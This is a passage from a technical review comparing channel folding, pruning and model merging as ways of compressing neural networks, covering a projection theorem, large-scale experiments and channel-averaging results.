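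The result is still strong evidence that channels are similar. Folding and pruning left networks of the same size, so the difference between them must come from what folding kept from the missing channels and from the repair. Wang and colleagues found that a similar repair hardly helped the pruned networks, at least on CIFAR-10. In Shu's experiments on ImageNet, by contrast, recalibration after regression raised accuracy considerably.

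On ImageNet, accuracy collapsed much faster for every method, including folding, in both ResNet-18 and VGG-11, though folding still did better than the alternatives at higher sparsity. Wang and colleagues attribute the faster drop to the dataset's greater complexity. This is plausible, since a network that has to distinguish 1,000 classes probably has fewer nearly interchangeable channels.

Folding also worked better in wider networks. Wang and colleagues paired each channel in VGG-11 with a similar one in the same layer, and the pairs were more strongly correlated when the network was three times as wide. Making ResNet-50 two or three times as wide improved its accuracy after folding on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Casper's group had found that wider networks have more linearly dependent channels. Such channels need not be similar to each other, but the folding results suggest that many of the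 extra channels in wider networks are.

Part of the improvement has simpler causes, though. In a wider layer, each channel can be matched with more channels, so its best match tends to be closer even if the channels are no more similar overall. A wide network also keeps more channels than a narrow one at the same sparsity. If a network's width is tripled and half its channels are then removed, it is still one and a half times as wide as the original.

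Whether pruning or folding works better also depends on how the network was trained. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, pushes many of them to almost zero. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11 trained with this penalty, pruning by weight size beat folding, presumably because it could delete channels that did almost nothing. But at 75% sparsity, a pruned network trained with the L1 penalty reached only 33% accuracy, whereas folding a network trained with the more common penalty on squared weights kept accuracy above 80%.

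### What the projection theorem guarantees

*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes folding's mathematical advantage over pruning by treating both as projections. A projection replaces a set of weights with the closest set that meets some constraint. Pruning requires certain filters to be zero, and folding requires filters in the same group to be equal.

Their theorem concerns one layer at a time. For any way of pruning it to $k$ channels, there is a way of folding it to $k+1$ channels that stays at least as close to the original weights. The proof puts all the filters that pruning would delete into one extra group and leaves the others alone. If there are $n$ of these filters, $w_1,\dots,w_n$, with an average of $\mu$, then

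$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|w_i-\mu\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|w_i\|^2-n\|\mu\|^2$$

The left side is the squared error from replacing the filters with their average. The first term on the right is the error from replacing them with zeros, as pruning does, so averaging is never worse. For the filters (3, 1) and (1, 1), pruning has an error of 10 + 2 = 12, while replacing both with their average, (2, 1), has an error of 2. The best k-means grouping with $k+1$ groups must have an error no larger than that of this grouping.

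Averaging 128 filters of equal length that are all perpendicular to one another reduces the squared error by only 1/128, or 0.8%. Averaging filters that sum to zero doesn't reduce it at all.

The extra channel is usually trivial, since keeping 129 channels instead of 128 is an increase of 0.78%. Saukh and colleagues found that in nearly all layers of trained networks, switching from pruning to folding reduced the weight error 10 to 100 times as much as adding one channel to the pruned layer. But the theorem doesn't hold without the extra channel. With the filters (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), pruning to two channels can leave no error, while folding to two leaves an error of at least 8, which comes from merging (0, 0) with one of the others. This example also suggests that networks trained with an L1 penalty suit pruning because they contain filters close to zero.

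The theorem says nothing directly about accuracy. Saukh and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the network's loss $L$ changes by at most some constant $\kappa$ times the distance the weights move:

$$|L(W)-L(W')|\le\kappa\,\|W-W'\|$$

This gives folding a smaller upper bound on the increase in loss, but the actual increase may still be larger than with pruning. For example, if $\kappa$ is 10, and pruning moves the weights by 2 while folding moves them by 1, the loss can rise by at most 20 with pruning and 10 with folding. The actual increases could still be 1 for pruning and 9 for folding. Distance between weights is also only a rough guide in networks with batch normalisation, where doubling a filter barely changes the channel's output.

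### Folding and pruning in more than 1,000 networks

Saukh and colleagues compared the two methods on more than 1,000 trained networks. These included 792 copies of ResNet-18 trained with different settings, 50 copies of a close variant, and 272 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. With both methods, they removed the same share of channels from each layer and applied the same repair to the convolutional networks.

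Folding usually kept more accuracy, and its lead was greatest at moderate to high compression. In the convolutional networks, it was ahead even before the repair. It was still ahead after one to five epochs of fine-tuning, although Mittal's and Li's pruning experiments suggest that longer training might erase such differences.

The comparison is large enough to make the general pattern convincing for the networks it covers. However, all the convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the only ImageNet results come from vision transformers. Folding was also compared mainly with pruning by weight size, which is a weak baseline on ImageNet. Shu found that it did worse there than random selection on ResNet-50 when both were followed by the same least-squares repair. The results therefore don't show that folding would beat a method that chooses channels jointly.

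Pruning sometimes did better than folding in networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, at very high learning rates. Saukh and colleagues connect this to sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly. At 40% compression, across ResNet-18s trained with Adam, the less sharp of the two compressed networks tended to be more accurate. The difference in sharpness between the folded and pruned versions had a correlation of −0.93 with the difference in accuracy, compared with −0.63 for ordinary gradient descent. When the loss is very sensitive to the weights, staying slightly closer to the original weights is no longer a reliable advantage.

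Folding still led, but by less, at very low compression, with extremely small learning rates and, for ResNet-18, with heavy random changes to the training images.

The reversal was clearest in small language models. Saukh and colleagues trained 18 models with 130 million parameters each and removed half the units in their feed-forward layers. Pruning did better in all six models trained at the lowest of three learning rates, and folding did better in the other 12. So the way a network is trained affects how similar its units are, or at least how much a merging method can gain from that similarity.

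### Merging channels within and between networks

Merging two networks into the space of one can also reveal how much redundancy a network has. *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, 2023) merges pairs of networks trained on different classes into a single network of the original width. At each layer, it puts both sets of channels together, measures the correlations between their activations, and averages the most similar pairs. It can average two channels from the same network, whereas earlier methods only paired channels from different networks.

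If half of each network's channels were exact copies of other channels, each network could shrink to half its width without loss, and both would fit into one network of the original width. Stoica and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with two layers. Allowing merges within each network should therefore help a lot if the networks have many similar channels, and very little if they don't.

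The table shows accuracy when the merged network has to choose among the classes of both original networks. For the third column, Stoica and colleagues merged only the earlier layers (13 of 20 for ResNet-20 and 22 of 50 for ResNet-50) and kept the later layers of both networks.

| Networks and classes | Merges only between networks | Merges within networks allowed | Earlier layers merged | No merging |
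|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 at 4× width, CIFAR-10 | 58.4% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-20 at 8× width, CIFAR-100 | 42.8% | 54.9% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-50, 400 ImageNet classes | 8.6% | 8.6% | 55.8% | 63.3% |

Allowing merges within a network made a large difference on CIFAR but none on ImageNet. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the best setting allowed more than 80% of merges to be within a network. Stoica and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet networks probably contain far fewer redundant features.

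However, the networks in this comparison differed in width as well as task. The CIFAR networks were four or eight times their normal width, while ResNet-50 was at its normal width. When Stoica and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, allowing merges within networks gave no advantage below about four times the normal width. The ImageNet result may therefore reflect a lack of spare width as much as a harder task. Errors can also build up when all 50 layers are merged, so the 8.6% doesn't measure how similar the channels are in any single layer.

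### Whether to compare weights or activations

The model folding paper found that k-means worked better than greedily merging the most similar channels. ZipIt! found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where greedy pairing reached 79.0% accuracy and k-means only 29.1%. One reason may be that model folding clusters weights within one network, whereas ZipIt! matches activations across two. K-means can also put dozens of channels in one group, while pairing limits how much information each average can lose.

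Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, separated deciding which units to merge from constructing the unit that replaces them. They tried basing each step on weights or on activations, in small fully connected networks that classify digits and items of clothing. On the digits, the best combination used weights to form the groups and activations to construct the replacements. All their merging methods that used weights or real images outperformed pruning by weight size on that task when they removed many units.

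Their construction step avoids the problem of averaging filters before a nonlinear function. They average the units' activations, calculate the input that would produce that average, and use regression to find incoming weights that approximate that input. This is possible because their networks use the sigmoid function, which has an inverse. ReLU has no inverse because it turns every negative value into zero. The ranking of methods may therefore differ in ReLU networks like ResNet-50.

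### Mixing channels along skip connections

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Entangled Residual Mappings*, did average all the channels in parts of a network, but they trained the network that way from the start. In an ordinary residual block, the skip connection carries each channel forward unchanged. They replaced each channel $x_i$ on that path with a mixture of itself and the average of all $n$ channels:

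$$x_i\;\rightarrow\;(1-\gamma)\,x_i+\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j$$

If three channels equal 4, 0 and 2, their average is 2. With $\gamma=0.5$, they become 3, 1 and 2, and with $\gamma=1$, all three become 2. The block then adds a separate contribution to each channel, so the channels can differ again.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-100 for a wide residual network.

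| Skip connection | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.12% | 80.56% |
| 10% mixing | 76.09% | 80.59% |
| 50% mixing | 75.63% | 78.97% |
| Full averaging | 72.57% | 75.89% |
| No skip connection | 72.47% | 77.55% |

Slight mixing was harmless, but on ImageNet full averaging was about as bad as removing the skip connections, and on CIFAR-100 it was worse. The average was apparently of little use to later blocks, even though the network could adapt to it throughout training. The skip connections were valuable because they preserved the differences between channels.

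Lechner and colleagues suggest that mixing makes channels learn similar features, and they show visualisations in which the first eight channels after the sixth block look alike. But to make the visualisations comparable, they loaded the ordinary network's trained weights into a version with 10% mixing. The channels therefore looked alike because each now contained a share of the same average, not because they had learned similar features. Networks trained with 10% mixing also lost almost no accuracy, so the visualisations don't explain the 3.55-point loss from full averaging.

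### Averaging channels indiscriminately

The most obvious test is to replace all the channels in a layer of a trained ResNet, or a random half of them, with their average and measure accuracy without retraining. Nobody seems to have published this test, though it may well be in an appendix. A few other experiments are similar.

Stoica and colleagues included a baseline that averages each channel of one network with the same-numbered channel of the other. Channel order is arbitrary in separately trained networks, so this amounts to averaging random pairs. On ImageNet the averaged network had 0.3% accuracy, when guessing would give 0.25%, even though they re-estimated the batch-normalisation statistics. On CIFAR-10 it had 43.0%. This is a harsh test because it averages channels in every layer and the two networks had learned different classes.

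*Channel Merging* (2024) compares ways of grouping channels when combining several specialised language models into one. Random groups did significantly worse than groups based on similarity. The folding used in Saukh's proof merges all the channels that pruning would delete into one group, however different they are. Saukh and colleagues found that this gave a smaller weight error than pruning but a larger one than k-means in every layer of ResNet-18. The accuracy of such a network can't be inferred from these errors.

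Averaging all the channels in a layer would probably ruin the network's accuracy in most cases. If all 2,048 values in ResNet-50's penultimate layer were replaced with their average, each class score would be a fixed multiple of that average plus a constant, so the network could distinguish images only by the size of the average. Averaging the channels inside a single block would probably do much less harm, because the skip connection would still carry the earlier channels past it.

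Averaging a whole layer would also be very different from keeping a random group of its channels. In the earlier example, any two of the four channels were enough to recover the signals $z_1$ and $z_2$. The average of all four is $1.25z_1+z_2$, which isn't enough, because it equals 3.25 both when $z_1=1$ and $z_2=2$ and when $z_1=2$ and $z_2=0.75$. So the fact that a random fifth of a layer can be enough to sort simple photographs is no reason to expect the average of the whole layer to be enough.
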